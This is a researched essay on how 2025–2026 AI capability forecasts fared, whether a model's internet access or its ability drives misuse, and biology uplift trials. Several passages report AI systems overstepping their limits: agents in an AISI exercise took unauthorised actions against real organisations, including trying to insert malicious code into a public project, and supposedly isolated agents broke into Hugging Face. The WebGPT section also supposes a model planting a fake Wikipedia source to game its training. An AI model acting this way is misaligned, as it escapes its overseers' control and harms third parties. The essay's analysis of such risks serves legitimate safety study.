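On 14 January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The best ECI score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median forecast of 169 for the end of the year was almost a pure extension of the trend. The record reached 174 in November, a gain of 20 points rather than the 15 she had predicted.

She set the time-horizon forecast in a similar way. The longest time horizon METR had measured was 4 hours and 49 minutes, at 50% success. Doubling every seven months would bring that to about 16 hours by December, and doubling every four months would bring it to 39 hours. She forecast 24 hours and gave an 80% chance that the result would be below about 40 hours.

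Seven weeks later she had given up that forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Of METR's 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

It may never be possible to score the 24-hour figure well. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. It has since added longer tasks, but the human timings remain a weak point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in these timings could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 24 hours might be anything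 from 10 to 55. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of growth rates are much easier to check than forecasts of horizon length in hours.

Cotra had also named ten tasks, giving models about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Her mid-year review in Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the tasks' status as of 13 August.

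| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Finish a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a very good ten-hour game: not done |
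| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: disputed |

The dispute over the mathematics paper is about the forecast's wording. Models had found proofs good enough to publish, but several people told Cotra that a model couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper alone. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast, so she decided it was wrong "in spirit".

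She concluded that models were reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count gives a similar answer, but it depends on one disputed paper. Her probabilities implied that models would complete about five of the ten tasks during the year, or three by mid-August at an even rate. She counted four, including the disputed paper, and without it progress was on schedule.

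Her forecasts have been both too high and too low. For 2025, she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

### Schrittwieser's extrapolation

In September 2025, Schrittwieser extended METR's trend and predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. Understanding AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of three hours. Starting from that figure, a model would reach eight hours in June 2026 at METR's older doubling time, or in February 2026 at the newer one. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

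The forecast came true about four months early at 50% success, but at 80% success the horizon was still only about three hours in September. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the middle third, but an employer would still need a person to do the last third.

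Schrittwieser also predicted that a model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. He relied on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that professionals in many occupations wrote from their own work. On that measure he was right within three months. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that using benchmarks such as GDPval to predict when AI will do people's jobs is fundamentally flawed, even though hundreds of experts worked to make GDPval realistic. METR's November 2026 update supports that doubt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models also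 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Claims by the heads of AI companies

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, marks this false in *2025 in AI predictions* and adds that counting lines of code would miss the point. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably interprets the claim as a prediction about Anthropic alone, and finds that even this was probably untrue seven months later. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) finds the prediction less laughable after a year than expected, and concludes that its main fault was being too simple.

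Anthropic's own figures don't show clearly how late the prediction was. The head of its coding product said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. By the middle of the year Anthropic gave a figure of 80%, and in October Infobae reported that a securities filing put September's share at over 90%. The share is unlikely to have fallen and risen again while models kept improving, so the figures probably measure different things.

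Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. When that didn't happen by the end of 2025, he repeated the forecast with a later date, telling the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of that year, as Mint's *Quote of the Day* (2026) reports.

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is some evidence that AI meets this standard in mathematics. In biology, an earlier Claude model fell far short of it, performing about as well as a single specialist on puzzles in real data.

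Altman has said he was roughly right about technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Thubron's *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. He had expected AI to eliminate entry-level office jobs faster than it has. Amodei similarly warned that AI could remove half of such jobs within five years, a period that ends in 2030.

Companies sometimes forecast too little progress. In 2025 OpenAI expected its 2026 models to make only "very small discoveries", with more significant ones from 2028, but one of its internal models settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

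### Which forecasts people remember, and who grades them

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve forecasts by August 2026. Four were wrong, and the correct one was about the Olympiad gold. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and modest forecasts that come true get little notice. Taylor found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress, but she similarly warned that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking short-term results from AI.

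Selection can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario read, four years later, like a slightly garbled history of the period. OpenAI hired him the year after he wrote it, and the scenario's success gave *AI 2027* much of its authority. Readers have less reason to return to scenarios that went wrong, so they can't tell from one famous success how many others failed.

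A survey that asks everyone the same questions in advance avoids this problem. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland reports that three of its staff who agreed to be named finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in such a survey about 2025. Those are good results, but Lifland chose the scoring method and judged the outcomes, so he kept his own rank private. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Success at predicting next year's test scores is therefore little evidence of who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

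These forecasts are rarely graded independently. The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario. Cotra graded her own tasks with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which gave different verdicts on the birthday party task. Her employer publishes the number that her time-horizon forecast is about.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which extended trends in effective compute to forecast AGI by 2027. It finds three on track, two undecided, two too early to grade and one wrong (that freely available models would fall far behind). Even an outside grader has to make judgment calls, and the predictions rated "on track" have not yet come true.

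Graders can reach opposite verdicts on nearly the same prediction. AI Forecast Ledger counts Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. The *AI 2027* team rated its own prediction that AIs would function more like employees that year as fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible because neither prediction defined how many companies or what kind of work would count.

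Some claims are too vague to be proved wrong. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that Altman and Musk have spoken of a singularity without defining it, and he lists several incompatible meanings. His own forecast for 2025 was more exact. He said that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a list that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on, and Taylor marks this forecast correct.

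### Compared with a forecast of no change

The simplest alternative to all these forecasts is to assume that little will change, but this does badly on measured quantities. Assuming that the top ECI score would stay at 154 in 2026 would have been off by 20 points so far, while Cotra's forecast was off by five. Her revenue forecast for 2025 was far too low, but assuming no growth would have been about twice as far off. The exception is SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, where assuming no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while *AI 2027* missed by 10.5.

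The result reverses for announced events. Someone who answered "no" to all five settled claims in AI Forecast Ledger would have been right about four. The exception was about mathematics, where even forecasters who extended trends mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

Sceptics of particular claims have also underestimated the trend. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was right to doubt Amodei's 90% claim, but thezvi notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

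Expert impressions have been less steady than either rule. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he compared the new ones to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin published a video on why experts expected AGI later than before, just as many of them were changing their minds. The ECI rose at about the same rate throughout this period.

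Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only if someone has measured the quantity over time. Cotra could add a year's growth to an ECI score, and Schrittwieser could count doublings of a time horizon. Musk's claim about AI surpassing human intelligence has no such measurements to extrapolate from, and four weeks before its deadline, "no change" is the better forecast.

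## Does a model's internet access or its ability drive misuse?

Forecasting more capable models also means forecasting what criminals and spies could do with them. Forecasters often add that misuse, meaning harm a person deliberately causes with a model's help, depends on the model's ability and hardly at all on its internet access. If they are right, keeping a powerful model offline gives little protection against misuse.

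### Three kinds of internet access

"Internet access" can mean three things. A model may have its own connection, through software that turns its output into web searches, emails or commands to other computers. The user can search the web, even if the model can't. And developers train models largely on text from the web, so a model knows a lot about the world even without a connection. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model couldn't look anything up, but it had learned from text written up to September 2021.

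The claim about misuse concerns the model's own internet connection. Training text is better counted as a source of ability, since leaving some of it out changes what the model knows. What a model adds is measured against what users can find by searching on their own, so trials often let both the group with the model and the group without it use the web.

### The argument over WebGPT

OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to answer questions by browsing the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explain that the model had live web access during both training and use, but could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. If it had been able to fill in forms, it might have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and training would probably have reinforced this behaviour. A capable enough model might get round such limits, but they judged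 WebGPT far too weak to do so. They wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before connecting more capable models to the web.

Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, defended this kind of research in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He argued that the more capable a model is, the less access to the outside world it needs to cause harm, so only heavy restrictions would make a real difference to safety. He thought such restrictions would hinder research in a way that was hard to justify. He preferred to discover problems while the stakes were low, but thought developers should be careful about training models on tasks that require real effects on the world.

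Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected later that year. He worried about training on the live web, where a model's actions can have permanent effects that supervisors struggle to follow, and where training rewards the model for acting as an agent. He didn't think WebGPT itself was dangerous. He accepted that isolating a model is expensive, but thought OpenAI should do it anyway. He thought even partial isolation would help by making it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works and how to manipulate people.

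Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had discussed the risks with the WebGPT team, replied that a model smart enough to be dangerous online would very likely be dangerous offline too. It would have better opportunities inside the company that built it, such as when helping to develop its successor. He argued that a developer can get the same useful work from a weaker model with more access or a stronger model with less, and he preferred the weaker model because he thought most of the danger came from intelligence. He also pointed out that WebGPT's training rewarded answers that human raters liked rather than long-term effects on the web. Habryka answered that intelligence has several dimensions, so a developer might prefer a model that is very good at its task but ignorant of much else.

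Much of this disagreement depends on how much more ability a model needs to do serious harm offline than online. If the difference is small, isolation protects people only briefly as models improve, but if it is large, isolation could work for a long time. Hilton had considered the second possibility and was not persuaded by it.

Two incidents in July 2026 bear on the dispute. The first happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence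 of real-world harm.

Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models also had the internet access that made such actions possible, but took none in 44 runs. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, much as Nakano and colleagues recommended in 2021.

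The same month, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident supports Hilton's view that only heavy restrictions can contain very capable models, although it did not involve misuse by a person.

### From an uncontrolled model to a malicious user

Hilton, Christiano and Habryka were all discussing models that act against their developers' wishes. An isolated model of that kind has to break out or persuade someone to help it. A malicious user is already outside and eager to help, so isolation should protect much less against misuse. The argument runs:

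1. A malicious user already has an internet connection.
2. The user can pass information between the model and the outside world.
3. What the user lacks is knowledge, skill and time, and a more capable model supplies more of all three.
4. Removing the model's own connection therefore removes little of its value to the user.

The first premise is hardly in doubt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who typically combined AI with their own websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several companies' models in one operation.

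Steinhardt's 2023 forecast supports the third. He pointed out that a model could practise finding and exploiting flaws in freely available software on its developer's own machines, where it is easy to check whether an attack has worked. It could therefore become very good at hacking before it touched anyone else's system. It would need to reach its targets eventually, but he didn't expect this to slow it down much. He also worried about manipulation, but a model would learn that by pooling what its copies picked up in conversations with millions of users, so access to people is part of what creates the ability.

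The second premise is the weakest, because passing information by hand is slow. If an attack takes 2,000 separate actions and a person needs a minute to carry out each one and report the result to the model, the attack would take 33 hours. Software that needs five seconds per action would finish in less than three. Against 50 targets, the person would need about 42 working weeks, while 50 copies of the model working in parallel would need no longer than one copy needs for one target. But for someone who wants a few pieces of advice or one finished program, passing messages by hand adds almost no time.

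An attacker can also automate the relay. Developers sell access to their models through programming interfaces, and a customer can write a short program that sends the model's output anywhere. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code already runs commands on the user's computer, where it can use the user's internet connection. To slow such an attacker, a developer would have to restrict automated use of the model as well as its ability to browse.

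Of the three positions in the WebGPT dispute, Habryka's concern about training applies best to misuse. Practice at acting over many steps makes a model a better agent, and a criminal can exploit that skill no matter who connects the model to the internet. Christiano's preference for a weaker model with more access applies less well, because a thief who attacks thousands of poorly defended targets may do very well with a mediocre model that has good tools.

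### The dispute over ChatGPT plugins

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* raised several objections. Until then, a person had to carry out whatever a language model suggested. Users already knew how to trick models into ignoring their safety training, and a tricked model could now act on its dangerous knowledge directly. Other people could attach the same plugins to models with weaker safeguards. The Center also thought plugins set a bad precedent for later, more autonomous systems. About a week after the announcement, Anthropic connected its own model to a service that operates more than 5,000 apps, a move the newsletter attributed to competitive pressure.

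OpenAI's testers found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. The company limited its own browsing plugin to reading pages and ran the model's code in an environment with no internet connection, but other plugins could still take actions.

Plugins gave skilled attackers little, because developers could already connect GPT-4 to almost anything through its programming interface. People who couldn't program gained more. OpenAI had also trained the model to recognise when a plugin would help, and outside developers couldn't easily do that training themselves. This makes it hard to separate access from ability, because a model that has learned to use tools well is more capable.

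The newsletter also cites an estimate that tools like these would raise the share of jobs potentially exposed to language models from 14% to 46%. The estimate covers legitimate work, but if tools make models that much more useful for office work, they probably make them somewhat more useful for fraud too.

### Better models with the same tools

Comparing successive models that have the same tools is one way to separate the effect of ability from that of internet access. AISI does this with a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. A later version of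 Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

AISI also measures models' time horizons on cyber tasks at 80% success, using a simple agent program and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out. However, only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of those.

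These results show that ability matters a great deal when access stays the same. They can't show that access is unimportant, because AISI connected every model to the simulated network and told it to attack. The networks also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The token limit matters too, because when AISI removed it, success rates became too high to calculate a horizon.

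Better models may also gain more from tools. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish fewer than one attempt in a thousand, so letting it act alone is almost useless. At 95% per step it will finish 19% of attempts, and at 99%, 72%. So Hilton can be right that a more capable model needs less access to do a given amount of harm, even though each extra tool helps an attacker more with such a model.

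### The same model with different tools

The reverse test would give two similar groups of attackers the same model and let only one group use agent software. No published study of cyber misuse appears to do this. The closest is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which gave risk scores from 0 to 100 to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Scores did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, among people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only agent tools.

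The comparison has several weaknesses, though it looks like good evidence that the model's tools don't matter. Four fifths of the people had used Claude Code, which leaves at most about 170 accounts without it. People also choose a tool to suit their task. And the score measures how concerning the activity was, including its potential impact, so a chat user who asked for something terrible could score highly without harming anyone.

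The most common kind of misuse was malware development, which depends least on the model's own access. About two thirds of the accounts, 560 of them, used Claude to help with it, and much of that work required no connection on the model's part because a user can copy code out of a chat window. The most worrying kind was hands-on work that benefits from access, in which Claude helped users move from one computer to another inside a network. Only 54 accounts did this. Their average score was 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, though part of that gap may arise because the score is based partly on the harm requested.

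The highest score, 100, went to an espionage group that had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of cyberattacks, compared with a median of 16 per account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because of the software it had built around Claude Code, which let the model carry out long stretches of the attack on its own. Most of the other accounts also had Claude Code, so having an agent tool did not by itself make an attacker especially dangerous.

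The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Models improved over that period, but so did agent tools and Anthropic's detection methods, and the study can't separate their effects.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) differ in how much they depended on the model's ability to act. In one, criminals used Claude Code in a large extortion operation. In the other, someone with only basic programming skills sold AI-generated ransomware, and mainly needed a model that could write the code.

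OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign a month later. According to AI Magazine (2026), it attributed the campaign to advances in intelligence, agency and tool use, without singling out any one of them. The two companies' findings are compatible because the espionage group used familiar techniques but needed far less human work to combine them. Guru and colleagues could also match all 13,873 malicious actions in their data to categories that security researchers already used.

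By 2026 this was common in the most serious cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A third attacked around 30 AI companies in four days. People passing messages by hand could hardly have kept up that pace, so the objection about speed and scale holds in practice.

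One espionage operation also resembled Steinhardt's forecast. Its agents searched for flaws in a major security product, and the operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in their own laboratory. The people involved included two undergraduates.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. It describes AI's contribution in terms of speed, scale and depth, but it had no comparison group of attackers without AI. The cases show what agents make possible, but we can't tell from them how much damage the same people would have done with only a chat window.

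An attacker gains a lot from a model that can act for hours without a person relaying each step, which depends on both the model's ability and the software around it. The model's ability to browse the web matters little to an attacker who already has an internet connection.

### Access to the model itself

Criminals also work hard to get access to the models. Anthropic found groups stealing its customers' credentials for AI services, and one political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access. The group that attacked the 30 AI companies was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. These attackers already had agents, tools and an internet connection, so their choice of target suggests that they expected a better model to be very valuable.

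Yet attackers did serious damage with less capable models. All the cyber operations that Anthropic described used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos models. That may be partly because of strong safeguards, which Anthropic says greatly reduce those two models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, rather than because attackers had no use for them. But OpenAI also says that malicious groups can cause real harm without the most advanced models. Once a model is good enough to work through an attack, the damage also depends on how many targets it can reach and how poorly defended they are.

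Developers can restrict their own products, and OpenAI bases its cyber safeguards on how capable a model is. They can't do the same for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can connect it to whatever they like, and no developer can later disconnect it. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short cyber tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks. It was therefore four to seven months behind the best closed models, while open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

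## What models add to what people can already find online

Anthropic had no comparison group for the attacks it described, but in biology researchers can create one. They recruit people who mean no harm, give them a task that stands in for part of a dangerous project, and let only some of them use a language model. The uplift is how much better the people with the model do than the people without it.

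### The internet-only control

Everyone in an uplift trial can normally use the web. When Anthropic described its early planning trials, it argued that a model should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative. A lot of biology is already public, so if the control group had nothing to consult, the model would get credit for facts anyone could find with a search engine.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in education, dexterity and motivation. If a share p₀ of the internet-only group and a share p₁ of the group with models succeed, the uplift can be expressed as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. The choice can change how large the uplift looks. A rise from 1% to 4% quadruples the success rate but adds only 3 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 75% adds 25 points but multiplies the rate by only 1.5.

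Both groups can search the web, so the participants' own access can't explain a difference between them. In some trials the models could also search, which might explain part or all of a difference. It is also getting harder to keep AI out of the control group, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results and trial organisers have to block them.

### Weak results in 2024

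The first well-known trials tested written plans. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people with varying expertise to plan a hypothetical biological attack. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use one of two language models. The plans' scores were slightly higher with one model and slightly lower with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

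OpenAI ran a similar trial with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse. On a ten-point scale, experts with the model averaged 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. All of these differences could have been due to chance.

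These trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit. They also tested written plans, which are of limited use to people who can't carry them out. Until 2025, hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer. In one of them, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure, some with a model and others with only the internet. The group with a model seemed to do somewhat better, but ten people are too few to establish a difference.

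### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial was far larger, and its results surprised most of the forecasters who had tried to predict them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

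Participants got goals but no instructions. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

The success rate for completing all three core tasks was 5.2% with models (four successes) and 6.6% without (five successes). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Given five successes in the control group, the group with models would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant in a conventional one-sided test.

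Hong and colleagues had planned their trial for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were much lower, and they estimate that at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore concludes only that the effect was probably not large.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI models as without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect, though the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker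 evidence than a test planned in advance.

The best sign of a benefit came from the core task of growing cells, which 69% of people completed with models and 55% without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people start and make more progress, but not to have helped many of them finish.

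Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

### Questions on a screen

A second trial, published the same month, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of questions and computer-based problems related to biosecurity. The novices had up to 13 hours for some of the problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts without models also answered four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

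The critical review *Novice Uplift?* points out that novices still got most of the work wrong when they used models, with accuracy rising only from about 5% to about 17%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may explain some of the novices' lead. The trial was also small, with 57 participants. Ten did the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and the other 47 mostly did one programming task each.

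Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives figures for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. Leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% alone. Some of those models are newer than the ones the novices used, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the novices and their models. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with models from the same period, which means people were ignoring good answers or failing to ask for them.

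### Why the two results are compatible

The interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62 and the interval for questions on a screen begins at 2.63, so they do not overlap. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the results. It is more likely that the two trials measured different things.

One difference is the room for improvement. If 55% of people can grow cells using only the internet, a perfect model could raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.8. The control group scored about 5% on Zhang and colleagues' questions, so a twentyfold improvement was possible.

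Laboratory work also requires the skill to carry out a correct plan. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of having a correct plan from 10% to 40%, but only one novice in eight can carry out a correct plan. The success rate then rises from 1.25% to 5%, which is still a fourfold improvement. But in a trial with two groups of 76, that would mean about one success in the group without the model and four in the group with it, a difference researchers could easily miss.

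Errors also do more harm in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong answer can waste weeks of work before anyone notices. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have caught many of those mistakes, but a novice had little to check the answers against.

Neither trial shows what a skilled user of models could do. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never gave the models a photograph of their work. Using the models more doesn't seem to have been enough, since heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

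### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the Active Site result as proof that the need for practical skill protects society from dangerous novices. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations by reviewing the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. They did this work for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, with RAND.

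Their most detailed evidence concerns one of the three core tasks, in which participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested wrong materials as well as the right ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the original count had made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

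| Stage | People with models still on course | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

The original count would mean that 12 of the 56 people with a workable plan, or 21%, could carry it out. On the new count, it is 12 of 29, or 41%. Nearly half of the 65 people who failed had a plan that could not have worked, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models had often given them incorrect advice.

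This points to the models' ability, because the lost participants went wrong at a stage that required no manual skill, and a better model could have told them which materials to use. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

Mistakes of this kind often disappear quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Stanford researchers Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 newer models. They classed 44% of the claims as expired and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired claims described failures of ability, such as inventing references. The researchers reran the original tests but did not repeat trials in which people had to act on a model's advice.

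A rough calculation shows why a repeat of the Active Site trial might still look disappointing. If a new model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had carried it out, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as before. In the original trial, a third of the people who completed this task also completed the other two. At that rate, about eight of the 77 (11%) would have finished all three. The control group had five successes, so the difference would not be statistically significant.

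The calculation could be wrong in either direction. The 29 people with workable plans may have been the most careful, in which case fewer than 41% of the others would have succeeded. But a newer model might give better help with manual work and the other tasks, and might persuade some of the 17 who never requested materials to keep going. Testing a new model on old conversations can show that its advice has improved, but not what a novice would have asked next or whether they would have followed it.

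### Trials with biologists

Anthropic tests people with much more training. It publishes the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. For the Claude Mythos Preview card in April 2026, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no weapons experience 16 hours each to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

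| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than six others who had only the internet. This is evidence of uplift for trained people, though the control group was very small. The trial is less reliable for comparing models. Opus 4.6 appears worse than Opus 4.5, but the biologists with Opus 4.5 had four days to use their 16 hours, and the others had three.

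None of the plans would have worked, because even the best one had two critical failures. A plan with four is no more usable than one with seven, except to someone who can find and correct the errors, which takes the expertise that the model is supposed to replace. The agents did about as well as the biologists who used the same model, so the biologists added little to the model's work, much like the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

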